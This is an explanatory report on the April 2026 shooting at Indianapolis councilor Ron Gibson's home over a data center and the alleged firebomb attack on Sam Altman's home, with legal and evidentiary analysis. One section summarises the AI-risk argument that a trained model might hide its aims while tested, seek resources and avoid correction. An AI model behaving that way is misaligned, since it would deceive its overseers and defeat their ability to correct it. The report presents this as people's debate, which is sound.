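# The shooting at Ron Gibson's home and the incidents at Sam Altman's home, April 2026

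## Two disputes about AI before April 2026

In April 2026, three incidents within a week raised fears of violence over AI in the United States. On 6 April someone shot at the front door of Ron Gibson, a councilor in Indianapolis, who reported 13 rounds and a note reading "No Data Centers". On 10 April a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 12 April police arrested two people over a gunshot near the same property. Many outlets reported that gunshot as a second attack on Altman, but OpenAI said it was unrelated to him.

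Gibson and Altman were each involved in a public dispute, but the two disputes were largely unrelated. People in Indianapolis were arguing about a building's noise, its use of power and water, and who would profit from it. The dispute around Altman's company was about whether advanced AI could kill everyone.

### The Martindale-Brightwood data center

A data center is a building full of computers that store data or run software, including AI models. It uses a lot of electricity, and often water for cooling. Demand for AI has sped up construction, and Indiana attracts developers with cheap land and the tax breaks its legislature approved in 2019, according to *Indianapolis council approves data center for Martindale-Brightwood* (2026), a report by the Indianapolis public broadcaster WFYI.

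The Indianapolis Recorder describes Martindale-Brightwood as a low-income, historically Black neighborhood. Railroads and lead smelting shaped it for decades, and those industries left contaminated soil when they closed. Elizabeth Gore, who chairs a local environmental justice group, told WFYI that residents had worked on the problem for more than 16 years. Hundreds of properties had needed cleanup because of high levels of lead from one former plant, American Lead.

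Metrobloks, a Los Angeles developer, applied in 2025 to build a data center in Indianapolis on nearly 14 acres near 25th Street and Sherman Drive, where a drive-in theater had closed in the 1980s. News reports generally called the lot vacant, though city planners recorded truck and trailer parking on it. The planners' analysis in the Metropolitan Development Commission's *Hearing Examiner (February 12, 2026) Meeting Agenda* (2026) describes two buildings with a combined floor area of about 168,000 square feet, and 36 electrical generators. Single-family houses stand across the street. Indianapolis had no zoning category for data centers, so Metrobloks asked the city to rezone the land from light industrial to a flexible commercial district. It also requested exceptions from that district's rules, including permission to build 70 feet high where the limit was 38.

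Metrobloks put its investment at $500 million. Mirror Indy (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, reported that the project would bring the city an estimated $10 million a year in property tax, and that the company had pledged $2.5 million for affordable housing and infrastructure in the neighborhood. Ernest Popescu, the company's chief executive, said the infrastructure money could rise to $20 million, depending on the size of the company's tax abatement (a temporary cut in property tax). *Residents leave data center meeting with more questions than answers* (Benson, 2026) reports that by October the company was offering $22.5 million, alongside a proposed $56 million package of tax incentives.

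Many residents thought this was a bad trade. Cierra Johnson, president of the neighborhood group One Voice Martindale Brightwood, called the $2.5 million "pennies in exchange for our health and well being". Opponents feared pollution, noise, higher utility bills and heavy use of water and power, and disliked giving tax breaks to a business with few permanent jobs. The site was near a public library and one of the area's only grocery stores. Johnson also told Mirror Indy (2026) that the neighborhood had its own plans for the lot, in line with a quality-of-life plan the city had already certified.

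Some of these objections find more support in the planning file than others. Noise was a real problem. The study that Metrobloks submitted found that the chillers and generators would exceed recommended levels unless the company put barriers around them, and the city's noise ordinance set no numerical limit to fall back on. The planners recommended approval anyway, on condition that Metrobloks build sound barriers, test equipment only between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. and explain how it would measure noise at the property line. On jobs the planners more or less agreed with the residents: they accepted a smaller parking lot because a working data center needs so few employees. (The Indianapolis Recorder cited earlier reports of "dozens" of jobs.)

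The water objection looks weaker, at least on the company's own figures. Metrobloks proposed a closed loop, which is filled once and then recirculates the same water. Filling both buildings would take about 66,500 gallons, less than a typical American household uses in a year. The company said it would buy power under contracts with the utility AES Indiana, and its attorney, Tyler Ochs, promised that it would pay all of the project's utility costs (WFYI, 2026). That promise addresses the fear that neighbors would pay for the data center's own connections, but it doesn't settle whether large new customers push up everyone's rates.

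Some opponents were more concerned about the precedent than about this one building. Josh Riddick, an organizer with the Black Church Coalition, told the commission that if a data center could stand in front of a grocery store, a library and homes, one could go anywhere. In February, six members of the City-County Council, the elected legislature of Indianapolis and Marion County, had asked Metrobloks to pause or withdraw its application until the city had decided what it expected of data centers. All six were Democrats, as is Gibson, so the dispute was not between the parties.

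The Metropolitan Development Commission, the appointed body that rules on land-use cases, had the first decision on the rezoning. On 12 February its hearing examiner, who hears cases before the commissioners do, recommended approval, and opponents appealed. On 1 April, five days before the shooting at Gibson's home, the commissioners held a hearing of roughly two hours and approved the rezoning by six votes to two without explaining their votes.

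### What Gibson did, and did not do

Gibson represents District 8, which includes the site. According to Mirror Indy, he told reporters in September 2025 that attorneys for Metrobloks had contacted him that summer and that he would not approve the project without community support. By October he was defending it. He told WFYI (2025) that it differed in technology, size and purpose from a data center that Google had proposed for 468 acres elsewhere in the city and then abandoned. He later sent the commission a letter of "strong support" (Mirror Indy, 2026), calling the project "a rare and significant opportunity" for a long-dormant site (WFYI, 2026). He spoke for it before the hearing examiner in February and before the commission on 1 April. After the April vote, audience members shouted at him.

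Several outlets then incorrectly reported that Gibson had voted for the data center. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Indianapolis city councilman says house was shot at* (2026) said so, and Broadband Breakfast's *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (2026) counted him among the officials who had voted 6-2. The official roster in the Metropolitan Development Commission's *Hearing (April 1, 2026) Meeting Notice* (2026) lists nine commissioners, five appointed by the mayor and four by the council, and Gibson is not one of them. Angelo's Fortune article, *A councilmember backed a data center project* (2026), also noted that he did not sit on the commission. The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member's home* correctly reported that he "spoke in favor". The council, where he had a vote, did not take up the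 rezoning until 4 May, four weeks after the shooting.

The mistake understates Gibson's influence. One vote would not have changed the 6-2 result, but under the city's procedure a councilor can "call down" a rezoning in his or her own district. This removes it from the batch of commission decisions that the council normally approves together and forces a public hearing and a separate vote, in which the full council can overrule the commission. Only the district's councilor can do this, as Mirror Indy (2026) explained when one of Gibson's colleagues tried in May and failed. Gibson had said he would leave the item in the batch, which nearly guaranteed its passage, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). His stated reasons were that the project met the city's land-use standards and would help the district "move from blight to opportunity".

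### The dispute over AI itself

Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It became widely known in late 2022, when it released the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and to make sure that everyone benefits. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

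Nick Bostrom set out the argument for that risk at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made it much more forcefully in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It starts with how developers make these systems. They train a model by rewarding results they like, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and they cannot reliably tell what aims it ends up with. Good conduct in tests is weak evidence, because a system with other aims could also behave well while people were checking. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and avoids correction, so it could come into conflict with people without any malice. The companies intend to build systems more capable than people at nearly everything, including strategy and weapons research, and people could lose such a conflict permanently. Engineers usually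 make a technology safe by learning from its accidents, which would be impossible if nobody survived.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave what is probably the main reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that capability is different from power: even a very capable system can do only what its access to money, machinery and networks allows, and people decide how much access to grant. Companies and governments adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm, and they can audit, restrict and monitor what they adopt. A system that pursued its goals destructively would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some risk remains, but they think drastic measures against it, such as confining advanced AI to a few licensed developers, would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

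Much of the disagreement is about whether there would be a warning. Ordinary safety work has a chance to catch dangerous aims if they first appear as small failures, but not if a capable system can hide them until it no longer needs to. The question was still unsettled in April 2026, and people who agreed on all the facts about existing models could still disagree about it.

Some campaigners want to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems until it can be done safely. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked laboratories to suspend the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on. In October 2025 the institute organized a second statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely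 and the public supports it. PauseAI, a group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, seeks an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general systems until developers know how to keep them safe and under democratic control. It holds demonstrations, organizes petitions and meets with legislators. The campaigners focus on governments because a company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals. Critics answer that a country that stopped alone would also fall behind other countries.

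A pause of this kind is different from a moratorium on data centers, which would temporarily halt new building projects. Legislators in several states had proposed such moratoriums by April 2026. A treaty on training could still allow Metrobloks to build, and developers facing a local moratorium could put the same computers in another county.

Most Americans who disliked AI in 2026 do not seem to have been thinking mainly about a treaty or extinction. Angelo cited a poll of registered voters in which 26 percent viewed AI favorably and 46 percent negatively, though those figures don't show why. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reported that other polls showed a majority pessimistic about AI's future impact, generally because of more immediate concerns such as automation at work and damage to human relationships. In June 2025, the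 Pew Research Center found that half of American adults expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 5 percent expected it to help. These polls don't explain why a particular person fired a gun or threw a firebomb.

### Allegation and proof

The evidence on the three incidents varies in reliability. The number of rounds and the time of the shooting in Indianapolis come from Gibson, who was at home, but nobody has cross-examined him. The police confirmed less. According to Mirror Indy (2026), they said that officers arrived at about 9 a.m., found evidence of gunfire at the house and believed the incident was isolated and targeted. A police release is official, but it is also early, brief and unsworn, and investigators may revise it. The federal case over the firebomb opened with a criminal complaint, which rests on an affidavit, a statement that an investigator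 swears is true. An affidavit is usually far more detailed than a release, and lying in one is a crime. Still, it gives only the government's side, and it has to show only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the offense. To win a conviction at trial, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, after the defense has had a chance to challenge the witnesses and documents. Until the accused is convicted or pleads guilty, the claims in a complaint remain allegations, and the accused is presumed innocent.

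## 6 April: thirteen shots at Ron Gibson's door

Ron Gibson, a single father, said he and his 8-year-old son were asleep at home in Indianapolis when someone fired 13 rounds at the front door between about 12:45 and 12:50 a.m. on Monday 6 April 2026, the day after Easter. The Indianapolis Recorder reported that the gunfire shattered a glass storm door and left bullet holes across the entrance. The bullets struck a few steps from the dining table where the boy had been playing with Legos the day before. Neither he nor his father was injured.

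Whoever came to the door also appears to have left a message. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* describes a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" in a zip-closed plastic bag. Police arrived shortly after 9 a.m., about eight hours after the shots.

### The eight-hour gap

Gibson gave two accounts of that Monday. In a written statement, which WRTV's *‘No Data Centers’* reproduced in full, he said that he and his son "were awakened by the sound of gunfire" and that he immediately ran to the boy and told him he was safe. From this statement alone, it is unclear why Gibson would have waited until 9 a.m. for the police if he knew that someone had shot at his house.

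Gibson told reporters that evening that he and his son had woken to the sound of breaking glass, but that he did not realize until the morning that bullets had broken the storm door, Axios reported. Indy Politics, a local news site, quoted him as saying he was shocked and frightened when he got up and "saw the gunshots".

The two accounts are probably compatible. Gibson knew what the noise had been by the time he wrote the statement, and people often describe a sound by its cause even if they learned the cause later. The accounts of his son are a little harder to reconcile. In the written statement the boy woke and needed reassurance, but Indy Politics reported that he was asleep when the shots were fired and quoted Gibson as saying that his son was "unaware of any of the events". The boy could have woken, been told that everything was fine and never learned that the noise was gunfire. Gibson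 also said that he had shielded his son from what happened.

This explanation still rests on one witness who had just woken up. Thirteen gunshots a few yards away are very loud, but in their statements that week, neither Gibson nor the police mentioned any neighbor who had heard them. Gibson also didn't explain how he knew the time so precisely, though he may have looked at a clock. None of this is a strong reason to doubt him, but nobody else publicly confirmed the time of the shooting, which nearly every news report repeated.

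The delay may have hindered detectives, because the shooter had eight hours to leave the area and dispose of the gun while the scene was open to anyone who walked past.

### What the police confirmed

In a statement, the police cited evidence of gunfire, said nobody had reported an injury, and said they believed this was an "isolated, targeted incident", according to PBS. "Targeted" suggests that someone chose this house on purpose, and "isolated" suggests that the police knew of no connected shootings, but neither word describes a motive.

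Gibson supplied the first photographs of the door, but he is not the only source for the damage. Fox News (2026) also ran Indianapolis Star pictures of crime scene investigators examining the bullet holes.

The headline figure of 13 rounds is uncertain. Gibson gave that number in his statement, but by the evening he was saying 13 to 15, according to Indy Politics. If he mistook the noise for breaking glass, he can't have counted the shots as he heard them, so he probably counted holes in the morning or heard a number from officers. Counting holes can give the wrong number, because a bullet can miss the door or make more than one hole. The police did not publish a count.

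Gibson was also the source for the note. He said it was on his doorstep, and most outlets repeated that, but The Indiana Lawyer and Fox News, which cited the local station FOX59, reported that it was under his doormat. *Targeted shooting at home of Indy city-county councilor includes anti-data center message* (Weddle, 2026) describes one of his photographs as showing the bag underneath a mat. A mat at the front door lies on the doorstep, so both versions could be right.

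If the bag with the note was under the doormat, someone must have walked up to the door before or after the shots, rather than only driving past. Gibson's statement attributes the shots and the note to one "individual", but he does not report seeing anyone in any of his published accounts. It is reasonable to infer that one person did both, but the police had not publicly confirmed it.

### Reactions in Indianapolis

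The City-County Council held its monthly meeting that evening. The Metrobloks rezoning, which the Metropolitan Development Commission had approved five days earlier, was not on the agenda. The council asked for extra security, and Indy Politics noted a visible police presence. A council spokesperson told Axios that committee meetings later in the week would probably have more security too, although no councilor had asked for individual protection.

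Gibson came to the meeting and spoke to reporters with other councilors around him. He told them he still thought he had "made the right decision" in supporting the project. He also said that his faith called him to forgive, and that he "would just ask why".

Gibson's colleagues in both parties condemned the shooting. The council president, Maggie Lewis, a Democrat, called it an act of intimidation and said that no official should have to fear for their safety because of their policy positions. She asked anyone with information to go to the police. At the meeting, she apologized to Gibson for what had happened, according to WFYI's version of the same report (2026). The Republican caucus was "outraged and disturbed", and its leader, Brian Mowery, told residents who disliked a councilor's decisions to use the ballot box. "This isn't the Wild West," he said. Mayor Joe Hogsett promised to use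 all available resources to find those responsible.

Metrobloks also put out a statement, saying that it was "shocked and deeply saddened" and that debate over public projects had to stay within the law (Sarnoff, 2026, *Shots fired at Indianapolis city councilman's home*).

The shooting put the project's opponents in an awkward position, since someone had apparently used their cause to frighten Gibson. Protect Martindale-Brightwood, one of the neighborhood groups fighting the data center, condemned the violence the same day. In a social media post that CBS News quoted, it also denied any connection with the note, saying that "any signage or messaging at the scene is not affiliated with our organization". In a separate statement, the group repeated its objections to the project and said that it would not let violence "define this movement".

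Some commentators linked the shooting to the opposition anyway. The conservative outlet The Daily Wire ran an article headlined *Anti-Data Center Campaign Targeted Lawmaker Whose House Was Shot Up*, which reported that left-wing activist groups had "targeted" Gibson on social media some weeks earlier. Its subheading quotes a complaint that he was "committed to delivering on behalf of the developer", which is ordinary criticism of a politician and contains no threat. The police had used "targeted" to describe a shooting, while The Daily Wire used it to describe a political campaign. The campaign shows that people were angry with Gibson, as the booing on 1 April already had, but it is not evidence that any of them fired a gun or encouraged someone else to.

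### The investigation up to December 2026

Indianapolis police are in charge of the case. Mirror Indy reported that the department's North District Violent Crimes Task Force had taken it, and an FBI spokesperson told ABC News that the bureau was only assisting. The FBI often lends local detectives staff and laboratories, so its involvement doesn't show that anyone was planning a federal prosecution.

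Gibson also thanked "Homeland Security", but did not specify whether he meant the federal department or Indiana's state Department of Homeland Security. Fox News, again citing FOX59, reported that the federal department was helping. Fox News asked that department for comment and printed no reply.

The police told Fox News that an evidence technician had photographed the scene and collected evidence, but did not say what the technician had found. Investigators would normally look for spent cartridge cases, which many handguns and rifles eject as they fire. The marks on a case can link it to other shootings through a national database, even without the gun. The plastic bag could carry fingerprints or DNA, and a camera on a nearby house might have recorded a person or a car. The police have released no results from any such work.

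The Recorder reported that detectives had no suspects and were asking anyone with information to call them or Crime Stoppers, which takes anonymous tips. The paper did not mention a reward.

As of 5 December 2026, there was no public sign that police had arrested anyone, named a suspect or released a description, or that prosecutors had filed a charge. The last official statement on the investigation appears to be the one police gave Fox News, which published it on 7 April.

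An arrest would very likely have made the news, because Indianapolis reporters kept covering data centers closely. *Indianapolis council president to ask for data center moratorium* (Anderson, 2026) reported on Lewis's plan in July, and the Indianapolis Business Journal published *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) on 4 December. The detectives' progress is harder to judge from the lack of news. They may have run out of leads, or they may suspect someone but have too little evidence to charge anyone, and police seldom announce either.

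### What the note shows about motive

Without the note, the shooting would have had many possible explanations. People shoot at houses, including politicians' houses, over debts, family quarrels and mistaken addresses. In August 2026 dozens of bullets hit a Georgia official's home. 95.5 WSB's *Two arrested after dozens of bullets strike Georgia official’s home* (2026) reported that police in Atlanta had arrested two people and said the shooting was not politically motivated.

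The note makes an unrelated quarrel or a wrong address much less likely, because it was about data centers and Gibson was the project's most prominent supporter on the council. He had spoken for the project in public five days earlier. Whoever left the note either opposed data centers or wanted others to think so.

People oppose data centers for many reasons, though, and the three words on the paper do not mention Metrobloks, the rezoning, Gibson or AI. The writer might have lived across the street from the site and worried about noise, or lived in another county and disliked data centers in general. Nothing in the message suggests a concern about extinction risk from AI, so calling the shooting an attack on AI goes further than the evidence. The note also contains no demand or deadline, so the shooting could have been an attempt to make Gibson change his position before the council voted,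 or a punishment for the position he had already taken.

It also doesn't show whether the writer belonged to any group. Protect Martindale-Brightwood's denial doesn't settle that, since a group would deny involvement either way. But nobody has published evidence against the group, and its work until then had been lawful, such as speaking at hearings. The writer could also have shared the movement's aim without ever having met its members.

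The writer could have wanted to discredit the opponents. Anyone who knew of the dispute could have written those three words. The shooting also hurt the opponents' cause, at least for the few days they had to spend denying a link to a gunman, and Gibson gained sympathy from both parties. Someone with a private grudge against Gibson could also have left the note to mislead detectives.

Neither theory has public evidence behind it, and the smear theory is hard to square with the project's prospects. The commission had already approved the project by six votes to two, and Gibson had promised not to pull it out for a separate council vote. A supporter of the data center would have been risking years in prison, and the life of an 8-year-old, to help a project that looked likely to pass anyway. An angry opponent acting alone is a simpler explanation and probably the right one, but that is a judgment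 about likelihood, and it would be unfair to hold it against the thousands of people in Indianapolis who dislike data centers.

Identifying a suspect would change this quickly. Detectives could compare handwriting, search the person's phone for its location that night and for messages about Gibson, and find out whether the person had shown any interest in data centers before April.

### Indiana offenses that would fit

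Nobody faces a charge, so the known facts can only be compared with Indiana's criminal code. The state ranks felonies from Level 6, the least serious, to Level 1, and classes murder separately.

Criminal recklessness (Indiana Code 35-42-2-2) is the closest match. A person commits it by recklessly, knowingly or intentionally doing something that creates a substantial risk of bodily injury to someone else. The basic offense is a misdemeanor, but shooting a firearm into an inhabited dwelling makes it a Level 5 felony, which carries one to six years in prison. Prosecutors would not have to prove a motive, or that the shooter wanted to hurt anybody. A defense lawyer might argue that bullets that stopped in the door never went "into" the dwelling. Even if a court agreed, committing the offense while armed with a deadly weapon is a Level 6 felony, which carries six months to two and a half years.

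Indiana's intimidation statute (35-45-2-1) would cover the political side of the case. A person commits intimidation by communicating a threat with one of several intentions, which include making people act against their will and making them fear retaliation for something lawful they have already done, such as speaking at a public hearing or declining to call down a rezoning. The statute covers threats expressed through actions as well as words, so "No Data Centers" could be part of a threat when accompanied by gunfire, though it would not be one on a protest placard. Using a deadly weapon in the course of the offense raises it to a Level 5 felony. Prosecutors would have difficulty proving what the shooter was trying to achieve, because they would need to connect the note to the shots and to a particular person.

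Attempted murder is a Level 1 felony, punishable by 20 to 40 years in prison, and would be much harder to prove. Indiana courts require a specific intent to kill, so recklessness about whether someone dies is not enough. A prosecutor could point to the number of rounds and the hour, when a family would usually be at home. But the shooter seems to have fired at a door in the middle of the night, when people are more likely to be in their bedrooms than behind it. The note might also help the defense, because a person who leaves a warning may well expect someone to be alive to read it.

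Criminal mischief (35-43-1-2), the offense of damaging another person's property without consent, would cover the damage to the two doors. It would probably be a misdemeanor, because the felony version generally requires at least $50,000 of damage.

Indiana prosecutors normally have five years to charge a Level 5 or Level 6 felony, which in this case would give them until April 2031. They can charge a Level 1 felony at any time.

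## 10 April: the firebomb at Altman's home and the attempt on OpenAI's headquarters

Four days after the shooting in Indianapolis, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, of Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning, so this incident left a much fuller record than the shooting. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) gives the most detailed official account, in an affidavit sworn on 13 April. Villalobos, an FBI special agent who investigates domestic terrorism, relied partly on other officers and witnesses and included only what was needed to show probable cause. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to the state charges.

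### From the house to the headquarters

According to the affidavit, Moreno-Gama went to two neighboring houses, both owned by Altman. At about 3:37 a.m. he allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail at the property. It set fire to the top of one house's driveway gate, and he fled.

Police responded at 4:12 a.m. and broadcast a description of the man to all officers, according to a department statement in KQED's *Man Threw Molotov at Sam Altman’s Home*. The department also emailed officers a photo of the suspect. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, obtained the photo, which showed a young man holding what appeared to be a bottle.

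Villalobos wrote that at about 5:00 a.m. Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, roughly three miles from the houses. Surveillance images in the affidavit show a man taking kerosene out of a backpack, carrying a chair to the glass doors and hitting them with it. In another image, security guards approach him while he holds the kerosene. The guards told investigators that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Villalobos gave this statement "in sum and substance", so it may not match the man's exact words.

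The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) says the guards stopped him from getting in. According to the police department, officers recognized him from the earlier incident when they arrived and immediately detained him. The official accounts don't mention a fire at the headquarters or suggest that he poured out any kerosene or broke the glass. Nobody was hurt there or at the houses.

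Witnesses told Mission Local that police vehicles were still behind tape outside the headquarters at 9:30 a.m. By about 1 p.m., the county jail had booked Moreno-Gama on allegations including attempted murder and arson. Prosecutors announced formal charges the following Monday.

### Conflicting times

Published accounts give times from 3:30 to 4:12 a.m. for the attack on the houses. The district attorney's release gives 3:30, and OpenAI's security team told employees it happened at 3:45. The Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) gives "about 4 a.m." KPRC's *Houston-area man facing federal charges for attack targeting OpenAI founder Sam Altman* gives 4:12 and attributes that time to Luke Martin, a deputy police chief.

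The affidavit's time of 3:37 is probably the most reliable. It is sworn and precise, and Villalobos had video from the property, although it is unclear from the affidavit whether the time came from a camera's clock. The times 3:30 and 3:45 appear to be roundings of the same moment. The 4:12 figure is almost certainly a mix-up, since the police had already given that as the time they responded.

This also lengthens the gap between the two scenes to 83 minutes, by the affidavit's times. KQED and the Associated Press both reported that the man reached the headquarters less than an hour later, which is true only if the count starts when police responded to the fire. He could have covered the three miles on foot in 83 minutes, so he would not have needed a car or an accomplice with one. The affidavit doesn't explain how he traveled.

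It is also unclear why police took about 35 minutes to respond. FOX 10 Phoenix reported that the call to police and firefighters came just before 4 a.m., which would mean about 20 minutes passed before anyone called. People at the property may have dealt with the fire first or not noticed it immediately.

### Evidence linking the two scenes

Villalobos compared the person's appearance in side-by-side pictures from the two locations and concluded that Moreno-Gama "appeared to be the offender" at both. The affidavit mentions no facial recognition, fingerprints or DNA, though investigators may have done such tests later.

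The Associated Press described the person in the images from the house as wearing a dark hoodie and pants, but Mission Local described a light-colored hoodie and sweatpants in the photo that police circulated. The most likely reason for the difference is that many security cameras use infrared light at night, which can make dark fabric look pale.

Evidence besides the clothes also supports a link. According to the affidavit, the arrested man was at OpenAI's headquarters with a jug of kerosene, a blue lighter and "incendiary devices". He also had a document, under Moreno-Gama's name, whose author wrote of having killed or tried to kill Altman. It would be a remarkable coincidence if someone else had thrown the firebomb 83 minutes earlier.

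His lawyers seem to have focused mainly on his intent and the seriousness of the damage, rather than on mistaken identity. Diamond Ward, a deputy public defender, called the case "a property crime, at best" in KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. In July she said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Because he pleaded not guilty, prosecutors must still prove that he was the man at both places.

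It is less clear what the "incendiary devices" were. Villalobos didn't specify how many there were or whether they were ready to use. The district attorney's account of the headquarters incident lists only a large jug of kerosene and a lighter. The suspect may have been carrying more firebombs, or the phrase may refer to materials for making one. The difference matters because a person with several finished firebombs could have attacked the building or the guards within seconds.

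### The gun

The district attorney alleged that Moreno-Gama had traveled from Texas with a knife, a gun and ammunition. Villalobos listed none of these among the items from the arrest. (The federal charge of possessing an "unregistered firearm" refers to the firebomb, which federal law counts as a firearm.) *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes police records that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained. According to those records, a hotel housekeeper found a firearm in a room in Moreno-Gama's name on 12 April, when he was already in jail.

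At a bail hearing in May, the prosecutor Heather Trevisan said that the suspect had wanted to kill the people in the house with the fire or "to flush them out and kill them when they left", Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reported. The second plan would have been hard to carry out with the gun in a hotel room. The affidavit describes him as fleeing after he threw the firebomb and doesn't mention him waiting for anyone to come out.

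The evidence published so far supports an attempt to burn the property much better than an ambush. He could still have had the gun at the houses and left it at the hotel afterward. The hotel is near Union Square, roughly between the two scenes, and 83 minutes would have allowed a stop. Prosecutors may also have unreleased evidence of the plan, such as messages or notes.

### Where the firebomb landed

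Accounts also differ on what the firebomb hit. Villalobos placed the fire at the top of the driveway gate. The Associated Press, describing the surveillance images, reported that the device landed on top of a metal gate and started a small fire. OpenAI's security team told staff that it "landed nearby and extinguished". Altman wrote that it bounced off the house, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. In July, ABC7 San Francisco reported that prosecutors said the suspect had thrown it over a fence.

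Some of these accounts could describe the same throw, since a bottle could clear a fence, hit a wall and spill burning fuel on a gate beside it. But the risk to anyone indoors depends on which version is right, because a firebomb that reached a wall could easily have gone through a window instead. The gate has the best support, since it appears in the sworn account and police found the damage there. Altman's version may also be correct, but he did not claim to have seen it happen in the passage that The Decoder reported.

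The damage was small. OpenAI's security team called it "minimal", and Ward spoke of "some damage to a gate". The state charges are consistent with this, since prosecutors charged a completed arson only for the gate and otherwise charged attempts. Neither the affidavit nor the district attorney's release gives a dollar figure for the damage.

The fire was out before the police came, but accounts differ on how. FOX 10 Phoenix quoted investigators saying it had "self-extinguished". Three days later, KPRC reported from the officials' news conference that witnesses had put out the flames. The difference affects how dangerous the fire was, since it was probably never close to spreading if it went out by itself on a metal gate, but might have grown if somebody had to put it out. The later account could reflect interviews that officers had not done on the first morning, but it isn't clearly more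 reliable, because in the same passage KPRC seems to have confused the time of the attack with the time of the police response.

### Who was in danger

Nobody has publicly established who was in the two houses. FOX 10 Phoenix reported that it was unclear whether Altman was at home, and the affidavit does not mention any occupants. The affidavit also does not identify which house he lived in, so the burned gate may have been at his residence or at the house next door. Hours after the attack, Altman published a photo of his husband and their toddler in a blog post, but that isn't evidence that they were there that night.

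The district attorney alleges in a release that the attacker chose an hour when his target "would be sleeping and most vulnerable". This allegation is about what the attacker expected, so it could be true even if Altman was away. Attempted murder in California requires an intent to kill and a direct step toward killing, so prosecutors would not have to show that Altman was in danger.

A security guard was at Altman's house, according to a CNN report that KVIA carried, and one of the two attempted murder counts concerns him or her. The public accounts do not specify where on the property the guard was. A guard by the gate would have been in much more danger than one watching cameras in another room, and could have been severely burned by a throw that did little harm to the building. The guard's position could also matter to intent, because the release alleges a plan to kill Altman and "anyone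 in the house at the time", which would not obviously include someone outside.

At the bail hearing, Trevisan said it was "frankly luck" that nobody had died or been injured. Judge Kenneth Wine ordered Moreno-Gama held, saying that it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently". Both views are compatible with the defense's point about the gate, because a firebomb that only scorches metal could trap a sleeping family if thrown a little higher or farther. The physical evidence shows that the fire was minor, but judging how close the throw came to being lethal would require a reliable account of where the bottle struck and where people were.

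### OpenAI's first statements

That day, OpenAI's corporate security team told employees that an "unidentified individual" had thrown an incendiary device toward Altman's residence, and reported no injuries. The passage of the message that Wired published and Mission Local quoted did not mention that the gate had caught fire, which the police confirmed the same day.

OpenAI also gave reporters a statement, in which spokesperson Jamie Radice said that someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and "made threats at our San Francisco headquarters". She said that the person was in custody and that OpenAI was helping the police, whom she thanked for responding quickly. The statement gave no motive and did not mention the chair or the kerosene, so people who read only that would not have known that the man had tried to get into the building.

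On Monday, after prosecutors announced the charges, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that violence against anyone had no place in a democracy, regardless of which AI lab they worked at or which side of the debate they were on, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

### The search in Texas

That same Monday, 13 April, FBI agents searched Moreno-Gama's home in Spring, a suburb of Houston. The bureau's Houston office at first called the search only a "court-authorized law enforcement operation", KPRC reported, and officials later confirmed that the agents had a search warrant. To get one, investigators must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime at the address.

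The agents stayed for several hours. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, reported the next day that it was not yet clear what they had found. Villalobos swore the affidavit on the day of the search and included nothing from the house. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), published the same day as the search, also mentions no discoveries from the house and quotes U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian saying that the investigation was only beginning. The first federal charges were therefore based on evidence investigators had gathered in San Francisco, a check of the federal firearms register, and an email that Moreno-Gama had apparently sent to his former college in Texas on the day of the attack.

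## What Moreno-Gama wrote and did before the attack

The email to the college contained a version of a document that police also found on Moreno-Gama when they arrested him. The document is the most direct evidence of motive, and he probably wrote it, since he had one copy with him and apparently sent another. Very little of it is public, and Villalobos quoted only a few lines in the affidavit and summarized the rest.

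### The three-part document

The first part is titled "Your Last Warning", followed by Moreno-Gama's name. In it, he wrote that he "killed"/"attempted to kill" Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". He also listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be investors, chief executives and board members of AI companies. The San Francisco District Attorney calls this a list of targets. Villalobos did not use that phrase, but the addresses are hard to explain otherwise because they appear alongside a call for killings.

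The second part is about "our impending extinction" and the danger the author thought AI posed to humanity. The third is a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine" and redeem himself.

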